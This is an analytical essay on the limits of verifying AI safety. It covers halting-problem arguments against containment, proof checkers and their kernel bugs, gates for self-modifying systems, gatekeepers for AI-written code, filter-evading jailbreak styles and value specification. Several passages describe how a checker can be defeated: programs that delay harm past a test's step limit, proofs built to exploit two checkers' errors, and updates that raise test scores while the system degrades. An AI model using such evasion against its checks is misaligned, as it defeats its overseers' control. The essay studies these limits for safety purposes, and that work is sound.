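People could check an AI system's program before running it, instead of supervising its decisions one at a time. Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive check, that a system meets a written specification. If one program could do this for every AI system, people would not need to predict or understand the systems. Theorems from the early days of computer science rule out such a checker, but they leave open many checks that people might want to make.

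### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers stops almost at once, and one that counts upwards without a limit never stops. Other cases are hard to judge. For example, a program might start from a positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, stopping when it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it reaches 1. The mathematician Lothar Collatz conjectured that it stops for every starting number. Extensive testing has found no exception, but a run that is still going after a billion steps might stop at the next step or never stop.

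The halting problem asks for one procedure that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program will stop. In 1936 Alan Turing and, independently, Alonzo Church proved that no such procedure exists. The modern version of the argument is short. Suppose that someone has written the procedure and called it `halts`. Someone else can then use it to write this program:

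```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Given the text of any program, `contrary` uses `halts` to predict whether that program would stop or loop forever with its own text as input, and then does the opposite. So when `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will loop. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` cannot be right about every program. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question about programs undecidable if no single procedure answers it correctly for all of them.

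In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns a program's results rather than its text. A checker can tell whether a program is longer than 100 lines. But no checker can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one password, or for every pair of programs whether they always give the same answers.

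### From halting to safety

The same goes for safety, and we can show this directly. Let `unsafe_action` be anything nobody wants a program to do, and let `other_program` be any program that runs in isolation, so that it can do no harm itself.

```
def suspect():
    other_program(its_input)   # harmless, but may never finish
    unsafe_action()            # happens only if the line above finishes
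```

This program is unsafe exactly when `other_program` stops. Suppose that someone had a checker, `is_unsafe`, that was right about every program. It would then solve the halting problem:

```
def halts(other_program, its_input):
    build suspect from other_program and its_input
    return is_unsafe(suspect)
```

Since nothing can solve the halting problem, no such checker exists.

The argument works for almost any meaning of "unsafe". Noetic Engines' *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) applies it to the seemingly modest requirement that a language model never write a sentence advocating violence. The essay describes a model that simulates an arbitrary program, writes a harmless sentence for each step, and advocates violence if the program stops. A checker that could always determine whether a model would ever advocate violence would again solve the halting problem.

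The proof rules out only a checker that always answers and is never wrong. People can still build a cautious checker that rejects every program it cannot show to be safe. It might reject `suspect` even when `other_program` never stops, so the unsafe action never happens. Because the problem is undecidable, a cautious checker must reject some safe programs, but the proof does not show how many, or whether people want to run any of them.

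### The claim that superintelligence cannot be contained

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). The press covered the argument in 2021, when a journal published a revised version of the paper under the same title.

They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act when there is no such reason. A box that let nothing out might prevent all harm, but it would not count as containment because it would also block harmless actions. A strategy that meets both conditions has to decide whether a given program with a given input will harm humans, and the argument about `suspect` shows that no procedure can decide this in every case.

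The result so far concerns all possible programs, but a superintelligence would be one particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. Under this assumption, it would be like an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs supplied to it as text. An engineer may know every line of an interpreter and still have no general way to tell what it will do, because that depends on the text it receives. For the same reason, no checker could be right about such a superintelligence for every input.

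Alfonseca and colleagues think the assumption is unavoidable for machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Engineers already verify programs in areas such as train scheduling, but only by restricting the programs and their inputs. Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence could not do its work under such restrictions.

The 2021 version also contains a concession, missing from the preprint, that in the best case people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. This is much milder than the title, since a small enough error rate might be all that safety requires. However, an error rate is an average over some set of programs. A checker that is wrong about one program in a billion would be excellent if programs arrived at random, but much less useful against a superintelligence that searched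 for a program the checker gets wrong.

### The reply from Cambridge

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge objected that engineers need to check only the program they chose to write, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have verified that an operating system meets its specification, and they can write programs to be easier to check.

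This point does not yet address the interpreter, which is also one particular program. CSER therefore adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a sensible system would choose routines that are likely to finish and be useful. A person with pencil and paper can also, in principle, carry out any program step by step, but hardly anyone concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

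The reply succeeds against the theorem, because undecidability does not stop anyone from proving that a particular AI system is safe. It fits less well with the systems that companies now build, which routinely write and run new programs. For example, the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that an Anthropic project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form generated 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Code like this has a purpose, as CSER would expect, but no engineer chose it line by line. Developers could forbid their systems to run code they have written themselves, but the systems would then be less useful.

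In its reply, CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but not in practice. Programs can be complex and have unintended consequences, which CSER calls "a great potential source of risk".

Even very small programs can be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, which are Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape) that leave as many symbols as possible on a blank tape before they stop. One machine with only five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2021, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. So people could work out whether particular programs stop, as CSER would predict, but it took decades.

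### Checking the checker

Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers, in which every checker needs another to check it, concerns how sure anyone can be of a single successful check and does not depend on the halting problem. He adds that the chain typically ends with a human being, whose inner workings nobody can verify. A checker cannot reliably verify itself either, because the error that makes it accept false proofs could also make it accept a false proof of its own correctness. He concludes that completely accurate verification is "not possible, even in theory", and that superintelligence is therefore unverifiable and potentially unsafe.

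Yampolskiy is right that certainty is out of reach, but that is true of every program, including the tic-tac-toe program he considers verifiable. The regress therefore cannot explain why superintelligence would be harder to verify than tic-tac-toe. The relevant question is how much doubt remains after checking, and Yampolskiy expects that further checking can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". A mathematical proof from November 2026 gives an idea of what that assurance requires.

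### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the proof's source code. The code is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

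Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, which checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate in cryptography. A person or an AI may find the proof by any method, and users need to trust only the kernel. The halting problem is no obstacle because the kernel only has to check the proof it is given, not decide whether an arbitrary statement is true.

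Errors are common in ordinary software. A program of 17 million lines would contain about 39,000 errors at the lowest rate Yampolskiy cites, 2.3 errors per thousand lines. A correct Lean kernel rejects a proof if even one step is invalid.

Several separately written checkers examined the proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a checker called nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. The next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People had good reason to believe the proof, although Radar Digital reported four days later in *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) that it still lacked a complete human explanation.

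### How checkers fail

The regress is practical as well as philosophical. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean's official kernel accepted although it was wrong. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the false proof exploited an error in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of another checker, nanoda, because of an unrelated error there. De Moura reports that his team released a fix within an hour of receiving a reduced version of the proof.

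If two checkers each accept one false proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. That calculation fails when someone constructs a proof to exploit the errors of both, as happened here, or when the checkers share parts of their design. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same error as the kernel because its programmer had copied the relevant part.

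In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that a specialised AI had found several more programming mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. So a second checker does help, but its users cannot multiply the two error rates to get the chance that both miss an error.

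Lean's developers responded with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false proof. Claude wrote the checker and this proof under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. Claude also helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it would be worrying if users had to trust it here. They rely instead on Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche. But con-leche is meant to catch errors in that same kernel, so the regress remains. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) adds that the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. He calls con-leche "not bulletproof" because the software that turns its code into a running program could also contain errors. The developers therefore made a version in a second programming language, which is unlikely to be affected by the same errors.

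An AI system might also look for such errors on its own. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit errors in Lean unless explicitly asked to. But people who use a checker to control a superintelligence cannot count on it to behave the same way.

*Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes belief in Lean-verified results as "basically an appeal to authority". That is true for most readers of the news about the Riemann hypothesis, but this authority is unusually easy to test because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Yampolskiy is right that some doubt remains, though in this case it is small enough for mathematicians to rely on 17 million lines that none of them has read.

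### Why "safe" is harder to check

A checker can establish that a proof supports a formal statement, but people have to judge whether it is the statement they meant. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Its formal version is one line of Lean that requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. That line was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.

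Even in mathematics, people can make mistakes when they state a claim formally. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that two positive whole numbers raised to a power above 2 cannot add up to another whole number raised to the same power. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so a version about natural numbers has to exclude zero. Other statements are much longer, such as a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, which relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib in November 2026. Xena also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

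*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the prose can be ambiguous. Like undecidability, this claim covers all possible texts, so it does not prevent experts from checking a single line about the zeta function.

Nobody has a formal specification of safety to check a program against. Alfonseca and colleagues assume one, in the form of a hypothetical checker that returns "true" if a program "is harmful to humans". They don't define harm because their proof works for any definition. But an engineer verifying a real system would need a definition. She would first have to specify what people want, which is difficult, and then describe the world in which the system will act. Seshia and Sadigh, whom Yampolskiy quotes, warn that it may be impossible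 even to list which features of a system's environment a model must include.

Engineers can state some parts of safety exactly. They could prove, for example, that a medical advice program never recommends more than a fixed daily dose of a painkiller, but the program could still recommend the wrong drug. To prove that it never harms a patient, they would need a precise account of the patient's body, what she will do with the advice, and which outcomes count as harm.

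## Checking restricted designs, finite machines and systems that rewrite themselves

The halting argument rules out a checker that works on every program, but the reply from Cambridge was that engineers need to check only the programs they choose to build. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tested how far that reply holds for AI systems, including those that change their own code and those that write new programs for people to run.

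### Systems designed to be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose that engineers instead build every system from a few components proved to be aligned, combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. Engineers could build infinitely many systems this way without having to check each one separately.

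Melo and colleagues assume a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They call a system aligned if the judge accepts its output for every possible input. One way to guarantee this is to run the judge on each output before releasing it and replace any rejected output with a harmless stock answer. This doesn't require anyone to understand or predict the network inside the system. A program that gives advice on painkillers, for example, would display "ask a doctor" whenever the dose it was about to recommend exceeded the maximum.

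The filter works only if the system finishes its computation, since the judge can't examine an output that never arrives. A neural network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers always finishes, but an agent that runs a language model in a loop may not. Melo and colleagues therefore require a forced stop, such as a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a goal under which the penalty for running longer eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter because it depends on the system pursuing the goal its designers wrote down, which is in doubt.

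The judge takes time to run, and the stock answers make the system less useful. Melo and colleagues also stress that a system can always halt without being aligned. Halting only makes its alignment decidable, and an exhaustive check may still take far too long. They suggest about 2^80 steps as a tractable limit. Ten characters of text take up 80 bits, so trying every ten-character input would already require 2^80 runs. At a billion runs per second, one computer would need about 38 million years.

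The filter avoids the exhaustive check but depends entirely on the judge. Melo and colleagues consider the main practical difficulty to be defining that judge. A judge that examines one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many outputs, as when an agent empties an account through transfers that are each below the limit.

### Finite machines

Undecidability results concern idealised machines with unlimited memory, but real computers are finite. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. If it runs for more than 2^*m* steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state and then repeat itself, so a checker could in principle follow it until it repeats a state.

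Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, agrees that exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed finite machine is safe. But a self-improving system may turn into a different machine, so he thinks a guarantee would have to cover finite machines of every size. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem rules out such a guarantee. For any program, there is a logical statement describing a complete run that ends with the program stopping. A finite structure fits that description if and only if the program stops. A procedure that could confirm, for every such statement, that no finite structure fits it would therefore also identify every program that never stops, and no procedure can do that.

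Trakhtenbrot's theorem is correct, but engineers need a guarantee only for the machines they have. A system that rewrites its code on a computer with *m* bits of memory is still limited to that computer's 2^*m* states, because the rewriting is part of the computer's run. The theorem matters only if nobody can put an upper limit on the hardware the system might come to use.

The number of states is a more serious obstacle. Gumbau Mezquita derives a trilemma in which no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound checker never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time even as systems grow. For fixed finite machines, the result depends on a standard but unproved assumption about the difficulty of computation. Engineers can still have any two of these properties. Exhaustive search is sound and complete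 but far too slow, while a cautious checker is sound and fast but rejects some safe systems. Preventing harm requires only soundness, so the trilemma doesn't rule out safety.

One of the five separate impossibilities that Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* also concerns finite checking. Yao argues that checking whether a policy (a rule that assigns an output to every input) is safe is coNP-complete, even if the checker tolerates small errors. Roughly, one bad input is enough to show quickly that a policy is unsafe, but nobody knows a kind of proof that would quickly show, for every safe policy, that it has no bad inputs. This is another worst-case result, and Yao assumes that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved it harmless on every input.

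Yao also argues that safe policies have measure zero among all policies, as a line has no area within a plane. If so, a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe, but someone who could identify a safe policy could still choose it deliberately. Melo and colleagues' filter takes a similar approach, since it makes a system meet the judge's standard by design.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

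Gumbau Mezquita's best-known claim is about self-modification. He considers a fixed rule that turns each version of a system into the next and makes at least one safe program unsafe. He proves, under some further conditions, that no algorithm can tell for every program whether the rule leaves its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status. He concludes that only narrow AI, by which he means a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, can have a lasting certificate of safety.

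This doesn't follow, because the theorem covers programs whose present safety is unknown, whereas an engineer would start from a version she had already checked. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rewriting deletes its answers to all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict this. The only undecidable question is whether the program was safe to begin with. Under other rewriting rules, however, it is undecidable whether a safe program will stay safe. With one such rule, the next version first runs whatever program the current version names, and answers only once that program has finished.

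Even for those rules, some changing systems can be certified, although no algorithm is right about every system. Suppose the painkiller program rewrites its advice every night but cannot alter the filter on its doses. No version will recommend more than the maximum, even if the program's behaviour never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita allows for such designs, noting that his theorem need not apply if a system can make only certain permitted changes, though he considers this a loss of some capacity for self-improvement. His argument therefore supports the more modest conclusion that no general method can certify systems that may rewrite any part of themselves in any way.

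### Checking each update

Engineers could also check each proposed update before it takes effect. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, call such a check a gate. They prove that no fully automatic gate can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. As in the halting proof, they construct, for any gate, an update that is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it.

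A gate can still be right about everything it accepts. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design, the Gödel machine, changes its own code only after finding a proof that the change is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that a gate of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements, but it can still accept others. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system also has to wait for the gate's decision before running the new version, because otherwise that version acts unchecked in the meantime.

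Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, tested a simpler gate on a neural network. It starts from settings known to be safe by some margin. If the margin is 10 units, and the relevant behaviour changes by at most 2 units for each unit of change in the settings, all settings less than 5 units away are safe too. The gate accepts changes within that distance and rejects the rest. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted 35.2 percent of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided Scrivens's estimate of the rate of change was correct. That test involved 147,456 adjustable numbers, but with a proven rate instead of an estimate, the guarantee held only for up to 17,408.

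Scrivens also compared this gate with classifiers, which learn to tell safe changes from unsafe ones but sometimes make mistakes. Over a million proposed changes, if no more than one wrong acceptance is expected, the best possible classifier could accept about 87 good changes, while a gate based on proof could accept about 500,000. The exact figures depend on how much safe and unsafe changes resemble each other.

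Gates that rely on tests can fail even without deception. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates in which the test score keeps rising while the system gets worse. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another. After five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the system can solve only five of the tasks. The remedy is to repeat the tests occasionally with a longer time limit.

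Gumbau Mezquita proves a related result about checkers that only observe how a system behaves on a finite set of inputs. For any such checker, there is a series of unsafe versions of the system that all behave well on those inputs, so the checker approves every one. The result doesn't extend to checkers that read the code, because these can establish facts about all inputs. For example, a checker can read a program that doubles whole numbers and prove that the result is always even, without testing each number.

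He also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to check a general system would have to be just as general, and so just as hard to check. But checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, which is why Lean's small kernel could check 17 million lines that it could not have written.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the theorems of Gödel and Turing, but proposes relying on disagreement among several AI systems instead of a guarantee for any one of them. This could help if the systems fail in different ways, but would help less if they make the same error, as two proof checkers did when they accepted the same false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture.

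### What evidence can settle

Many AI systems now write programs that people run, so someone has to decide which ones to allow. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper with two sets of rules, one for permitting programs and one for forbidding them. Every verdict must rest on a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

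If a program must never perform some forbidden action, the number of steps after which the action occurs is a certificate of the violation. But no set of rules provides a correct certificate for every program that never performs the action. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. In his tests it ran for a million steps without a violation, which does not establish whether it is safe.

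It is harder still to check that a program's published output does not depend on a secret, or that the program eventually answers every input. No set of rules can confirm all violations of these two requirements either. For example, a program that has not answered yet may be about to answer, or it may run forever.

Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events can settle it permanently. He therefore advises people who write rules to require programs to do something visible, such as publish a signed statement before acting. Such a rule is easier to confirm but protects people less, since a program can publish the statement and then do harm.

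He also shows that any sound set of rules fails to certify some safe program not much longer than the rules themselves. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If the rules are sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever, which makes it safe but useless. Any sound set of rules also fails to certify infinitely many other safe programs, though perhaps none that anyone wants to run.

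### Time limits and lists

A time limit makes all three requirements decidable. A checker can run a program in isolation for a million steps to see whether it performs the forbidden action in that time. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program. His proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict the checker reaches about that program before time runs out is wrong.

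A finite machine can still be impractical to check. Checking a program with *m* bits of memory can take about 2^*m* steps and needs roughly *m* bits of memory or more. The result is less discouraging for programs with a short time limit, because running them in isolation takes about as much computation as running them normally.

A gatekeeper must admit certain safe programs and refuse all unsafe ones, but it may admit or refuse the remaining safe programs, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this if and only if an algorithm can decide membership in some list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The Linux operating system already applies this principle to eBPF programs, which extend the core of the system. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe.

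No such list includes every safe program, and how much users lose by accepting an incomplete one depends on the list. Pérez-Acle measured this loss for very simple machines, using a crude list of those with no forbidden action anywhere in their design. It included 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

### Random programs and hostile ones

To find out how often ordinary programs cause trouble for a checker, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. He ran each one for a limited number of steps and approved it if it had not performed the forbidden action in that time. He separately worked out whether the programs would ever perform the action, for example by showing that a run had ended or had begun to repeat itself, and excluded the programs he could not settle.

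Only 1.6 percent of the programs were unsafe, and these typically violated the rule between the second and the sixth step. A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2 percent of those with 24. A test of 16 steps missed 2.9 percent of the longest programs, and one of 32 steps missed 0.2 percent. A test of 64 steps missed two programs in total, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. The true rates could be higher, because the programs he excluded may include some that violate the rule very late.

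For secrecy, the test compared what each program published under two values of the secret. Longer tests did not remove every error. From 64 steps to the maximum of 4,096, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 percent of compliant programs, depending on program length. The 5,434 programs wrongly rejected at 4,096 steps all published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run had published more than the other when the test stopped.

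Pérez-Acle also ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small version of the language. Every unsafe program performed the forbidden action by the sixth step. Methods that give a verdict only when they have conclusive evidence correctly determined whether the program was safe in 98.2 percent of cases and gave no verdict in the rest.

The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle built such programs, each only a few hundred characters long, for eight checkers at eight time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run was always right, but the other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated half the run and one that searched the code for the forbidden action.

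He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is mildly reassuring about accidental errors, although the code that AI systems write is not random. It offers no reassurance about an author who wants to get something harmful past the check, because they need only one program that works. That program doesn't even have to refer to the checker. For example, a program that counts to 1,000 before doing anything harmful will pass the same 128-step test that caught every unsafe program in the random sample.

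A hostile author has no such advantage over a gatekeeper that admits only programs it can prove safe. Unless its own code contains an error, the gatekeeper rejects every unsafe program, whoever wrote it. But it can only rule out behaviour that someone has defined exactly. In Pérez-Acle's model, the forbidden action is a single marked instruction, and he points out that this is not a model of harm.

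People who try to get dangerous information out of chatbots are hostile authors too. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US standards institute NIST, claims that some forbidden prompts will get past any set of filters. He describes attackers who hide their requests in poems, role-play or pictures made of keyboard characters. These attacks are good evidence that present filters are weak, but his proof does not show that every filter must fail. It adapts a theorem by Gregory Chaitin to show that, for some forbidden prompts, a filter can never prove that the shortest program that prints the prompt is longer than a certain length. The length of the shortest program measures how far the prompt can be compressed, which a filter does not need to know to block the prompt. For example, a chatbot that accepted only a fixed list of harmless questions would let no forbidden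 prompt through, though it would be too limited for most people.

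## Telling a machine what people want

A gatekeeper can enforce only written rules, and nobody has written down most of what people care about. Value specification means conveying to a machine what people want it to do or care about. People can do this by giving it instructions, letting it watch how they behave, or scoring its results. Researchers have published impossibility results about all three methods, and these apply even to a machine that serves one person and never has to settle a disagreement.

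### Ambiguous instructions

In *Impossibility of Unambiguous Communication as a Source of Failure in AI Systems*, Howe and Yampolskiy (2021) argue that natural language is ambiguous at every level, including sound, grammar, meaning and context. A single instruction can contain all four kinds of ambiguity, as when a gardener tells a robot, "Dust the leeks with the white powder."

- "Leeks" sounds like "leaks", so the robot might go and look for a dripping hose.
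- "With the white powder" could tell the robot what to use, or which leeks to treat.
- "Dust" can mean sprinkling powder on something or wiping it off.
- The sentence leaves out how much powder the gardener wants, and whether the robot should spare the leeks she plans to eat tonight.

The robot could therefore put powder on clean leeks or remove it from dirty ones. Howe and Yampolskiy give a more dangerous example, "Eliminate the target with the bomb", which could be an order to bomb someone or to kill someone carrying a bomb.

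Context often settles such questions. If the shed contains no white powder but one row of leeks is covered in it, the gardener probably wants the robot to clean that row. But the most likely reading can be wrong. Howe and Yampolskiy imagine two business partners who have always accepted each other's contracts. An AI negotiator trained on that record would also accept the first contract that one of them wanted to refuse.

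To show that ambiguity is inevitable, they model a conversation as a process with two states, ambiguous and clear. Each utterance either keeps the conversation in its current state or moves it to the other, and both outcomes always have a probability above zero. If the conversation never ends, it will become ambiguous at some point with probability 1. If each utterance has a 1 percent chance of introducing an ambiguity, a conversation of 100 utterances stays clear throughout about 37 percent of the time, and one of 1,000 utterances about 0.004 percent of the time.

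The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion follows almost immediately from the premise that every utterance, however careful, has the same fixed chance of introducing an ambiguity. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the result as proven "under strict assumptions". Howe and Yampolskiy also acknowledge that a finite conversation may contain no ambiguity, and that speakers can resolve one by clarifying what they meant. In their model, every ambiguity is eventually resolved, also with probability 1, so safety depends on whether this happens before the robot acts.

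### How people manage

People cooperate through ambiguous language every day. *On the origin of ambiguity in efficient communication* (2011) describes ambiguity as unavoidable in natural communication, like heat in a thermodynamic process, and not just as an imperfection. Ambiguity can even help. *Ambiguity Can Compensate for Semantic Differences in Human-AI Communication* finds in computational models that a moderately ambiguous code can compensate for differences in what two communicators mean by their signals. A machine may therefore benefit from using such a code at first with a new user.

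Where mistakes have serious consequences, people can restrict their language. Howe and Yampolskiy mention controlled languages, which keep only the unambiguous part of a natural language, and codes that a receiver can decode in only one way. Such a code guarantees that the robot recovers the gardener's exact words, but she and the robot must still agree on what the words refer to. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) similarly notes that Claude Shannon's theory of communication assumes the rules for encoding and decoding are known and fixed.

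A machine can also ask what a person means, as Howe and Yampolskiy recommend for systems that can detect ambiguity. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure it has understood the gardener, and a mistake would ruin 200 leeks. Acting at once would ruin ten leeks on average, while a question would take her a few seconds to answer. If she is away, the robot can treat one leek and wait, so that she can still decide about the rest.

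Neither precaution helps if the robot doesn't notice that the instruction has a second reading. Limits on its actions can still prevent harm. Howe and Yampolskiy describe a self-driving car that hears "Drive me up to Oxridge" as "Drive me off a bridge". They note that the error endangers the passenger only if a spoken command can override the system that keeps the car on drivable ground.

### Inferring wishes from behaviour

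People can't put all their wishes into words, so researchers have tried to let machines infer them from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes someone's choices and works out a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the person values it. Most methods assume that people choose what is best by their own standards, apart from random mistakes, but many mistakes are systematic. A machine that observes a smoker buying cigarettes every day may infer that he wants to smoke, even if he has been trying to quit for years.

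To correct for such mistakes, the machine has to infer the person's way of choosing as well as his wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They call the way of choosing a planner. It turns wishes into actions, and it includes all of a person's irrationality. Suppose a café offers a woman tea or coffee every morning and she always takes tea. At least three combinations of wishes and planner fit her behaviour perfectly:

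| Her wishes | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Her planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants tea | 1 | 0 | She takes the drink she values most |
| She wants to avoid tea | −1 | 0 | She takes the drink she values least |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | She takes tea, whatever she values |

Suppose a woman chooses tea every morning. If she wants tea, a helpful machine should bring her tea. If she wants to avoid it, the machine should bring coffee, and if she wants nothing, either will do. Watching her for more mornings doesn't help, because each of these possible wishes can be paired with a planner, meaning a way of turning wishes into behaviour, that predicts tea every time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the same is true of any behaviour and any wishes. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the wishes and just produce the behaviour.

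Most people would reject the last two rows of the table as far-fetched, but a machine that prefers the simplest explanation might not. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the combination of wishes and planner. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed combination is about as simple as the original.

The combination in which a person wants nothing is simpler than a realistic one. Any combination that fits her behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce all of it. Saying that she would act this way whatever she wanted adds almost nothing to that information, while a realistic account must also separate her mistakes from the choices that reflect her wishes. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead the machine to an account that nobody who knew her would believe.

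This part of the argument is less rigorous than the one-line proof. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claim is false in some contrived languages. They restrict it to "reasonable" languages, but how to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that machines can learn what people want, but conclude that designers have to supply "normative assumptions" about people's wishes or planners, which nobody can deduce from observation. For example, designers might assume that a person's calm decisions reflect her wishes better than her angry ones. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people already share many of these assumptions.

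Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier methods that model particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and infer a person's preferences at the same time. Such a method could work out that the smoker wants to stop, provided its model of his bias is roughly right. If the model is wrong, more observations may not reveal the error.

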